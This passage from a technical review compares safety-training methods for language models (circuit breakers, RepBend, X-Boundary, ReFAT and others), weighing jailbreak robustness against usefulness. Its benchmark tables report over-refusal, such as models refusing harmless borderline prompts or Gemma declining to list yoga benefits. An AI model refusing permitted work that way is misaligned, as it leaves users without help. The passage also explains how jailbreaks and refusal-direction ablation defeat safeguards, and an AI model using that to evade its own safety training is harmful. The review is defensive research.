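The Llama-2 result is harder to reconcile with the 96.2% compliance in the original paper. The two groups used different harmless prompts and perhaps different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and such a large gap suggests that LAT's side effects depend heavily on the test conditions. If the retested models used the same benign losses as the originals, the model trained with cross-entropy again did worse, but the comparison is again between different models.

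### CAPO: no harmless examples at all

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed a second method alongside CAT that has no retain set. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) uses the same attacks on embeddings, but trains on a comparison between the refusal $r$ and the harmful answer $t$. Its loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \ln\frac{f_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(r \mid x)} - \ln\frac{f_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(t \mid x)}$$

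The margin $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack. Its target is $1/(2\beta)$. For Gemma-2B the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.25, which gives a target of 2. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the original model's ratio.

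According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this loss implicitly minimises the KL divergence from the original model, which prevents a collapse into refusing every prompt. They therefore train without harmless data.

The argument has a gap, because CAPO's training prompts are all harmful. Suppose that, on one of these prompts, the original model assigns probability $e^{-1}$ to the refusal and $e^{-40}$ to the long harmful answer. Now take a model that replies to every prompt with the refusal, at a probability so close to 1 that its logarithm is practically zero, and that assigns probability $e^{-41}$ to the harmful answer. Its margin is $(0+1) - (-41+40) = 2$, exactly the target, so its loss is zero. The loss doesn't penalize this model for also refusing to give a bread recipe.

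The loss doesn't even keep the model close to the original on harmful prompts. If the refusal and the harmful answer both become a thousand times less probable, the margin stays the same, and the lost probability can go to any other text. In the theory behind preference losses, the KL penalty applies to all possible answers, but training on one refusal and one harmful answer per prompt constrains only the ratio of their probabilities.

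CAPO's finite target limits how far the loss pushes the model. The gradient is zero when the margin reaches 2, and above 2 the loss pushes the margin back down, whereas DPO's loss always rewards a larger margin. CAPO also starts from a model that answers harmless requests and trains only small added matrices. Together, these limits may well leave harmless behaviour mostly intact, even though the loss would allow it to collapse.

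That is roughly what happened in the main experiments. After CAPO, Phi-3-Mini answered 90% of the 40 plainly harmless requests and scored 7.53 on MT-Bench, compared with 65% and 7.39 after CAT. CAPO also cut PAIR's success rate on this model from 40% to zero, while CAT left the rate unchanged. Gemma-2B still answered all 40 harmless requests after CAPO, but its MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.58, about the same as after CAT. So CAPO preserved usefulness about as well as CAT, whose training data were seven-eighths harmless. The two methods also used different refusal losses, so this doesn't show that CAT's harmless data had no effect.

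Other settings did cause a collapse. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different values of $\beta$ and different limits on the attack. As $\beta$ fell from 0.5 towards zero, which makes the target margin grow without limit, MMLU fell from about 38% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. At one end of the range of attack limits, MMLU was zero, which is below chance and suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. CAPO's loss therefore does not prevent collapse by itself. It worked when the researchers chose a modest margin and attack strength, and they needed tests of usefulness to find those settings.

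### Training on 66 statements

Le and colleagues go further and leave out harmful requests too. Their method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), applies LAT to 66 short statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express traits such as malice. During training, the attacker changes the hidden states to cause the wrong response, and the model learns to give the right one anyway.

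They compare their 66 statements with 150,000 harmless examples for LAT and 200,000 for CAT. Those are dataset sizes, and a training run may use far fewer examples. CAT's run of 780 updates, each with 56 harmless examples, used at most about 44,000, which is still far more than 66.

None of the 66 statements is a request for help, so the set doesn't directly teach the model to keep answering such requests. It does rule out the simplest collapse, in which the model refuses everything, because such a model would fail on the 45 statements it should agree with. But the model could still collapse into treating every request as a statement to agree or disagree with.

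The table shows results for LPA and for a longer-trained version that Le and colleagues tuned for robustness.

| Model | Training steps | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Accuracy on harmless prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 25 | 99 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 7.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11 | 0 | 3 | 99 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 7.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 0 | 3 | 88 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 4.67 |
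| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 40 | 15 | 78 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 6.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 34 | 11 | 79 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 6.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17 | 16 | 6 | 60 | 46.3 | 23.7 | 6.06 |

On Llama-3, LPA stopped nearly all GCG and PAIR attacks and preserved far more mathematical ability than LAT did. The paper reports a maximum utility loss of 0.9%, but Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell by 7.6%. Llama-2 kept its capabilities largely because the training had so little effect, and GCG attacks still succeeded 34% of the time.

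Early stopping seems to largely take the place of a benign loss here. The two Llama-3 versions used the same statements and system prompt, but the one trained for seven more steps scored 4.67 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for the other. Le and colleagues searched over many settings and kept the most robust model that lost no more than 2% on MMLU, excluding models that often got stuck repeating themselves. Harmless data therefore still helped preserve the model's behaviour, because it was used to choose among finished models.

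However, MMLU was a poor guide to over-refusal. On OR-Bench's hard set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, LPA refused 97.3% and LAT refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues describe the difference as better calibration, but both models are close to useless on such prompts. The paper gives no figure for the original model, so it is unclear how much of this over-refusal came from the training.

### A KL penalty under attack

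In LAT, the attacker changes the hidden states only when the request is harmful. A model could therefore lower both losses by learning to refuse whenever its hidden states are unusual, without learning to recognise harm. It might then refuse unusual but harmless requests too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, apply the attack to harmless requests as well. Their penalty is

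$$L_{\text{benign}} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, v_k)\big)$$

where $y$ is the original model's own answer and $v_k$ is a vector that the attacker adds to the trained model's hidden states. The reference model runs without the attack. The trained model has to answer harmless requests normally while under attack, so the attack itself no longer signals that it should refuse.

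Chen and colleagues also change the attacker. They argue that an attacker aiming at one fixed harmful answer exposes the model to too narrow a range of bad behaviour. Their attacker uses no harmful answers and instead learns 64 vectors at layer 10, measuring the average shift that each causes at layer 20. It maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts. This norm is large when the shifts are large and point in different directions.

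The retain set is small, with 1,000 prompts from UltraChat and 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. Training also uses 1,000 harmful prompts. The table compares the results with those of targeted LAT, which Chen and colleagues also ran. The AlpacaEval figures use the original model as the baseline, at 50%, and the last column gives the average score on tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness.

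| Model | Version | OR-Bench refusals (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 5.58 | 50 | 79.4 |
| | Targeted LAT | 21.51 | 47.47 | 75.1 |
| | Target-free | 12.48 | 48.53 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 9.97 | 50 | 63.9 |
| | Targeted LAT | 38.44 | 46.31 | 61.9 |
| | Target-free | 19.52 | 47.55 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 1.21 | 50 | 58.1 |
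| | Targeted LAT | 4.67 | 47.02 | 56.8 |
| | Target-free | 4.15 | 48.47 | 57.3 |

Usefulness on ordinary requests declined little, with no average test score falling by more than 2.6 points. Two thousand harmless prompts can therefore be enough to preserve usefulness, at least with LoRA and a KL penalty. One reason may be that each example provides more information with a KL penalty, which covers the probability of every possible next token and not just the one in a written answer.

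Target-free training also did better than targeted LAT on every measure in the table, but the results don't isolate the effect of computing the benign loss under attack, because the attacker changed at the same time. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the attacker alone, but they measured only robustness.

Over-refusal remained the weak point. The refusal rate on OR-Bench roughly doubled for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 and more than tripled for Mistral. On Mistral, three of the four rival defences that Chen and colleagues tested refused less often. Refusals rose even though half of the retain set came from OR-Bench, with no overlap between training and test prompts. The increase could well be larger on borderline prompts from other sources.

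## Preserving hidden states

A KL penalty compares two models' predictions, which come from the last layer. A benign loss can also compare the hidden states that lead to those predictions. Each layer passes its hidden states to the next, so if they stay the same on harmless text, everything the model computes from them also stays the same.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built both halves of the training objective from hidden states. Their method, Representation Rerouting, uses no attacks during training. They reasoned that a harmful answer passes through much the same hidden states whichever jailbreak led to it, so training can disrupt those states directly. With $h_\theta$ for the trained model's hidden states and $h_{\theta_0}$ for the original's, the objective is

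$$L_{\text{total}} = c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\theta_0}(z),\, h_\theta(z))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\big\|h_{\theta_0}(u) - h_\theta(u)\big\|_2$$

where $z$ is harmful text and $u$ is text from the retain set. The first term, the rerouting loss, uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The second term, the benign loss, is the Euclidean distance between the old and new states. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift from the rerouting loss towards the benign loss as training goes on.

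If training moves a two-number hidden state from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the dot product of the old and new vectors is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The vectors are at right angles, so the rerouting loss is 0, which is ideal on harmful text. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the vectors, √(1² + 7²) ≈ 7.07, so the same change is heavily penalized. The table gives both losses for some other changes.

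| New state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 50.2 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss depends only on direction, so stretching a harmful state doesn't lower the loss. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the state is at right angles to the original, and then it doesn't push the state any further.

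Zou and colleagues don't square the distance, so its gradient has the same length however far the hidden state has moved. The distance therefore resists a small change as strongly as a large one, unlike the KL penalty.

An uncensored language model generated the harmful text, which consists of short requests and answers. Llama-3 already refuses most such requests, so its harmful training text contains only the answers, which put the model into the states it would reach after a successful jailbreak. The retain set for both models combines UltraChat with XSTest. For Llama-3, it also includes refusals of harmful requests, which helped preserve capability.

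Training runs for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which takes about 20 minutes on one A100. The rerouting loss applies at layers 10 and 20. LoRA adds trainable matrices to layers 0 to 20 and leaves the layers above unchanged.

The table shows scores before and after training. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday situation. The attack success rate is an average over ten test conditions, one of which has no attack.

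| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| MMLU (%) | 59.1 → 58.9 | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | 42.9 → 44.1 | 78.6 → 78.5 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 84.8 → 82.6 | 78.6 → 76.8 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests (%) | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| Average attack success (%) | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

These losses are far smaller than those of R2D2 or CAT. Zou and colleagues report a drop of less than 1%. That is true of MT-Bench and the six-test average, but both models lost about two points on HellaSwag. Refusals of ordinary user requests also rose slightly.

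The choice of hidden-state distance can't fully explain why capability drops so little. Representation Rerouting also uses a bounded refusal loss, a short training run and no attacks in training, and any of these could help preserve capability. Zou and colleagues varied the refusal loss but not the benign loss. On Mistral, replacing the cosine loss with one that pushes hidden states towards a random vector lowered the average attack success rate from 7.0% to 2.8% and the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1, so the refusal loss accounts for part of the result.

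### Nonsense where other models refuse

R2D2 and CAT train on a written refusal, which teaches the model what to output in place of the harmful answer. The rerouting loss doesn't specify a replacement, since it is zero for every hidden state at right angles to the original. Almost any direction is close to a right angle in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's hidden states, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Few of those directions are likely to resemble the states that normally precede a refusal.

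The unchanged upper layers then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, and probably turn them into more or less arbitrary tokens. The model has to continue from these tokens, so the answer doesn't recover.

Zou and colleagues observed this by giving the trained Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and comparing its hidden states with the original model's. At layer 5, below the layers they had targeted, the states hardly changed. From layer 10 upwards, the cosine similarity dropped sharply before the model had written anything. When they disguised a key word in the opening, Mistral's states changed only after it had begun to write. They say this delay is common under attack, and that the model starts a harmful answer but lapses into meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous.

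Llama-3 can still refuse in plain words when a harmful request is undisguised, because the retain set preserves its refusals. It produces nonsense mainly when an attack has bypassed those refusals.

Nonsense works as well as a refusal for safety, but it is worse for a user with a harmless question, because a refusal at least makes clear what went wrong. Nonsense is also harder to measure, since a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will miss it. Zou and colleagues therefore counted text as a refusal if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, was too high for normal prose. They suggest that a deployed system could detect the change in the hidden states, stop the answer and show a standard message instead.

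### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, combined a hidden-state distance with a KL penalty. Their method, RepBend, minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\theta_0} \,\|\, f_\theta\big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The four terms do the following:

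- $\|v_s\|_2$ is the distance between old and new hidden states on the retain set, taken at every layer. Minimising it keeps those states in place.
- $\|v_u\|_2$ is the same distance on harmful requests with harmful answers, from layer 20 to the last layer. The minus sign rewards the model for moving these states away.
- $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average cosine similarity between the trained model's states on different harmful requests. Rewarding it gathers those states around one direction, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text.
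- The last term is the usual KL penalty, computed on the retain set.

RepBend's retain set includes 10,000 UltraChat conversations and the harmless part of a 10,000-example sample from WildGuardMix, a dataset with both ordinary and jailbreak-style prompts. It also includes harmful requests followed by refusals, so RepBend preserves the original model's refusals as well as its helpful answers.

Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with the circuit breaker models that Zou and colleagues had released and with others that Yousefpour's team trained on its own data. In the table, the attack column averages eight tests. The XSTest score covers both safe and unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure only over-refusal. The next column gives the share of harmless but jailbreak-style prompts that each model answered, and the last averages eight capability tests.

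| Model | Version | Attack success (%) | XSTest score (%) | Jailbreak-style harmless answered (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 60.6 | 85.8 | 100 | 59.2 |
| | Circuit breakers, released | 11.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| | Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| | RepBend | 3.2 | 84.9 | 93.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 34.0 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
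| | Circuit breakers, released | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| | Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| | RepBend | 3.1 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

RepBend blocked more attacks than either version of circuit breakers, but it lost slightly more capability, 1.2 to 1.5 points compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for circuit breakers.

The released circuit-breaker models did much worse here than in Zou and colleagues' own tests. The Llama-3 version answered only 52.4% of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, though it scored as well as the original Llama-3 on XSTest. That score partly reflects training on the test, since XSTest was in its retain set. The version Yousefpour and colleagues retrained answered 89.2%, probably because its training data included harmless prompts in a similar style. They also trained it for 200 steps instead of 150 and used larger loss weights, which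 may also have contributed.

The released Mistral model also did badly at writing code, which Zou and colleagues had not tested. Its score fell from 37.2% to 19.6%, while the retrained version scored 38.6%. This loss is not visible in the eight-test average because the same model gained on mathematics.

Models trained with RepBend still sometimes produce garbled text. Llama-3 did so for 3 of 320 harmful requests, and Yousefpour and colleagues observed more of it with Mistral. They suggest that a model with weaker safety training needs its states moved further, which makes garbling more likely.

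### A failed replication

RepBend's results depend heavily on how it is trained. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers and RepBend on two other models. Their attack score is a judge's average harmfulness grade, rescaled to 0–100.

| Model | Version | Attack score | XSTest refusals (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 7.55 |
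| | Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 69.8 | 74.8 | 7.74 |
| | RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 5.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 8.24 |
| | Circuit breakers | 50.9 | 5.7 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 7.91 |
| | RepBend | 1.9 | 100 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 trained with RepBend refused every safe XSTest prompt and received the lowest possible grade on MT-Bench, yet it lost only 0.1 points on MMLU and about 1 point on GSM8K. Some of these refusals may have been garbled text, because the judge was instructed to count replies without content as refusals too.

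A benign loss should prevent this collapse, and RepBend has two. Chua and colleagues could not run the original training script with their software, so they wrote their own version. One possible cause of the collapse is that their version squares the distances, while Yousefpour and colleagues' published algorithm does not.

Squaring the distance matters because the term that pushes harmful states away has no lower limit. A plain distance $d$ gives the push a constant strength $\alpha$, while $d^2$ gives it a strength of $2\alpha d$, which grows as the states move further away. Squaring also weakens the term that keeps harmless states in place when they have moved only a little. Training could therefore diverge in the squared version and remain stable in the original.

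Tuning is another possible cause of the over-refusal. Yousefpour and colleagues searched over loss weights, learning rates and training lengths, and warn that RepBend can be sensitive to these choices. Chua and colleagues used RepBend's published values on new models. They did adjust circuit breakers for Qwen2.5, raising the loss weights and training for longer when the standard settings had little effect, but attacks remained fairly successful. The retest therefore doesn't show that RepBend must cause over-refusal, but developers can't assume its published settings will work on a new model.

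### X-Boundary

Circuit breakers train the model to change its hidden states on harmful text and keep them on harmless text. This is easy when the two kinds of text produce clearly different states, but hard for borderline prompts, such as a question about how a drug harms the body. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the hidden states of models after several kinds of safety training and found some borderline states mixed in with the harmful ones. Disrupting the harmful states will then disrupt those borderline states too.

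Their method keeps the two losses of circuit breakers and adds a third:

$$L_{\text{total}} = c_r L_{\text{retain}} + c_e L_{\text{erase}} + c_s L_{\text{separate}}, \qquad L_{\text{separate}} = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(r),\, h_{\theta_0}(b))\big)$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ is the Euclidean distance on the retain set, and $L_{\text{erase}}$ is the rerouting loss on harmful text. $L_{\text{separate}}$ averages over pairs of examples, where $b$ is a borderline prompt with a helpful answer and $r$ is a harmful request with a refusal. It falls to zero when the states in each pair are at right angles.

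To separate harmful states from borderline ones, the separation loss moves the states of refusals away from those of borderline prompts. Lu and colleagues argue that this works because the other two losses together turn most harmful states into refusal states. But the retain set also contains refusals, and the retain loss holds their states in place. The separation and retain losses therefore oppose each other, and the result depends on their weights.

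The rest of the retain set consists of UltraChat and borderline prompts from OR-Bench with answers by GPT-4o. Few borderline examples were needed: 500 for Llama-3-8B, 200 for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Qwen2.5-14B.

Lu and colleagues added training data to stop multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation. They added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the average refusal rate across four sets of borderline prompts: XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest.

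| Training | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 17.1 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| + harmful multi-turn data | 34.8 | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| + borderline prompts in the retain set | 19.8 | 19.4 | 28.2 |
| + separation loss (X-Boundary) | 14.8 | 11.9 | 19.8 |

Much of the over-refusal came from the extra harmful data, which raised the refusal rate about twofold or more while the benign loss stayed the same. The same data also made the models far more robust. On Llama-3, the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, fell from 36.5% to 16.5%.

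Borderline prompts then reduced refusals more than the separation loss did. On Llama-3, they cut refusals by 15 points, and the separation loss cut another 5. Part of the 15-point drop comes from OR-Bench, which supplied both training and test prompts. The separation loss also helped on prompts from other sources, cutting refusals by an average of almost 10 points on the other three test sets with Qwen2.5-7B.

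X-Boundary kept nearly all of this robustness. ActorAttack succeeded 16 to 17.5% of the time on the three models. X-Boundary lost at most 0.6 points on either capability benchmark, MMLU or GSM8K, and circuit breakers did about as well.

The largest difference was on Qwen2.5-14B. On average, the model refused 48% of borderline prompts after training with circuit breakers and multi-turn data, 8% after training with X-Boundary, and 5% before either. X-Boundary's shorter training run (260 steps, compared with 360 for circuit breakers) may explain part of the gap, although the two trained models were about equally robust.

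Lu and colleagues also trained two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, X-Boundary cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 55.4% to 13.3% and kept the model's score on a mathematics competition at 50%. The average solution to the competition problems shrank from about 15,700 tokens to 13,300, which could matter on harder problems. Harmful reasoning tended to turn into gibberish, so they wrote rules to detect the gibberish, stop the model and insert a refusal.

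### What each loss leaves free to change

With circuit breakers, the layers above 20 are frozen, so if every token's state after layer 20 is exactly the same as before, the next-token probabilities are too. A hidden-state distance of zero at that layer therefore guarantees a KL penalty of zero. The reverse is not true, because a model can make the same predictions from different hidden states, so the hidden-state loss is stricter in that sense.

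In practice neither loss reaches zero, and the two then penalize changes differently. In the earlier example of the user who asks how to kill a Linux process, suppose the model can open its answer only with "Use" or "Sorry". Suppose also that the last hidden state is (10, 1), where the second number is the logit of "Use" minus the logit of "Sorry". The probability of "Use" is then 73%.

Moving the state to (12, 1) leaves that probability unchanged. Moving it to (10, −1) lowers the probability to 27%, so the model will usually refuse. Both changes move the state a distance of 2, so the hidden-state loss penalizes them equally. The KL penalty is 0 for the first change and about 0.46 for the second.

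A penalty on hidden-state distance restricts many harmless changes, while a small movement in the wrong direction can still cause a refusal. A KL penalty doesn't directly constrain the internal computation, which gives training more room to build robustness, but it protects only the predictions on the retain set's text. Two models can make the same predictions at every token of that text and still differ internally in ways that affect other prompts.

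RepBend's ablation supports combining a hidden-state distance with a KL term. When Yousefpour and colleagues removed the KL term on Llama-3, the model complied with fewer XSTest prompts, even though the hidden-state distance still applied at every layer. However, a large KL weight made harmful requests succeed more often.

The KL penalty had a similar effect in Chua and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with cross-entropy on refusals and UltraChat raised its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 10.9% to 23.9%. With a KL penalty on UltraChat as well, the rate was 6.5%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 7.06 to 7.41. The average attack score also rose, from 18.0 to 23.3.

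HARC adds a more selective hidden-state loss to the KL penalty. It uses two directions, one associated with recognising harm and the other with refusing. On harmful requests, training pushes the hidden states further along both directions. On harmless requests, it penalises movement along either, and only the KL penalty limits other changes. This is roughly what is needed in the Linux example, because the loss resists movement towards a refusal and ignores movement that doesn't affect refusal.

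HARC lowered XSTest refusals further, to 3.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, while average capability stayed at the original level. The runs without the selective loss omitted both its harmful and harmless halves, so they don't show which half reduced the refusals. In larger models, however, HARC raised the refusal rate on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

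## Harmless data in refusal-feature adversarial training

Most of the methods covered so far use harmless prompts only to help preserve the model's existing behaviour. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) also uses them to help define the attack that the model trains against.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged its hidden states over each set. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. At layer $l$ it is

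$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(u)$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. With $\hat v$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, the operation

$$h' = h - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top} h$$

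removes the part of a hidden state that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers call this ablation. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

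A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), describes several directions for different kinds of refusal instead of a single one, though they share a large common component. Ablating the direction linked to safety also brought over-refusal close to zero, so justified and mistaken refusals seem to depend on much the same direction. The training data may help create this shared direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the ease of ablating refusals in a 1-billion-parameter model to the repetitive openings of the refusals used in training.

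In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states on harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak attack, including GCG and PAIR. All four attacks moved the states roughly against the refusal direction, towards those of harmless prompts. Resetting the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests made the attacks far less successful. Ablating the direction during training can therefore simulate a jailbreak without having to search for one.

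Yu and colleagues describe ablating the refusal direction as close to the worst possible change to the hidden states. They tested this by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random ones, which is weak evidence because a random direction in thousands of dimensions rarely has much to do with refusal.

### How ReFAT works

Training repeats four steps:

1. Every 4 updates, the algorithm samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer, since the direction changes as the model does.
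2. With probability $p = 0.5$, it ablates the direction on the harmful prompts, usually in the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. It trains the model to give a written refusal to those prompts.
4. It trains the model to give helpful answers to harmless prompts, without changing their hidden states.

Write $H(x)$ for the hidden states on a prompt and $\tilde H(x)$ for the same states after ablation. The objective is then

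$$L_{\text{total}} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(r \mid x, \tilde H(x))\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(r \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid u, H(u))\big]$$

The first two terms form a toward loss on the refusal $r$, and the third is the benign loss. ReFAT has no away loss. Each update takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT.

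The training data contain 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 UltraChat examples, both from the circuit breakers training data, plus 150 prompts from XSTest. Llama-3-8B generated the answers to the XSTest prompts, so Llama-3 is trained on its own answers to those prompts, while Mistral and Gemma are trained on Llama-3's.

A small example shows how the harmless prompts affect the attack. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the states average (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction is the first axis. Ablation turns a harmful request's state of (6, 3) into (0, 3). But harmless prompts average 1 on this axis, not 0, so the new state doesn't quite match a typical harmless one.

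Yu and colleagues found such an offset in Llama-3-8B. When they attack a finished model with ablation, they add the harmless average back, which would give (1, 3) in the example. They leave it out during training because adding it slowed training and made little difference in early tests. A model could in principle learn to refuse whenever the component is missing. It evidently learns more than that, since ReFAT also protects well against the attack with the average restored.

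The refusal direction captures any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in style. XSTest supplies about 3% of the harmless data, so a random sample of 32 contains one of its prompts on average. The simulated attack therefore makes harmful requests look like ordinary conversation, and XSTest's borderline prompts barely affect the attack.

A narrow sample of harmless instructions can also leave gaps in the defence. Some GCG attacks still worked on the trained Llama-3 by getting it to respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues note that such text is very different from the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction, and suggest using a more varied set.

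### ReFAT against other defences

Yu and colleagues trained three models with LoRA and compared ReFAT with four other methods. Plain refusal training uses ReFAT's data without ablation. R2D2 and CAT use the same harmful and harmless prompts. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last column gives the success rate of ablation as an attack.

| Model | Version | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Ablation success (%) |
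|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| | Refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| | R2D2 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 90.2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| | CAT | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| | LAT | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
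| | Refusal training | 6.70 | 58.2 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| | R2D2 | 6.97 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| | CAT | 6.85 | 57.6 | 83.6 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| | ReFAT | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| | Refusal training | 6.46 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
| | CAT | 6.50 | 50.9 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 |
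| | ReFAT | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

ReFAT lost at most 0.7 points on MMLU and 0.26 on MT-Bench. On all three models, it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than plain refusal training, so the ablation did not visibly reduce answer quality.

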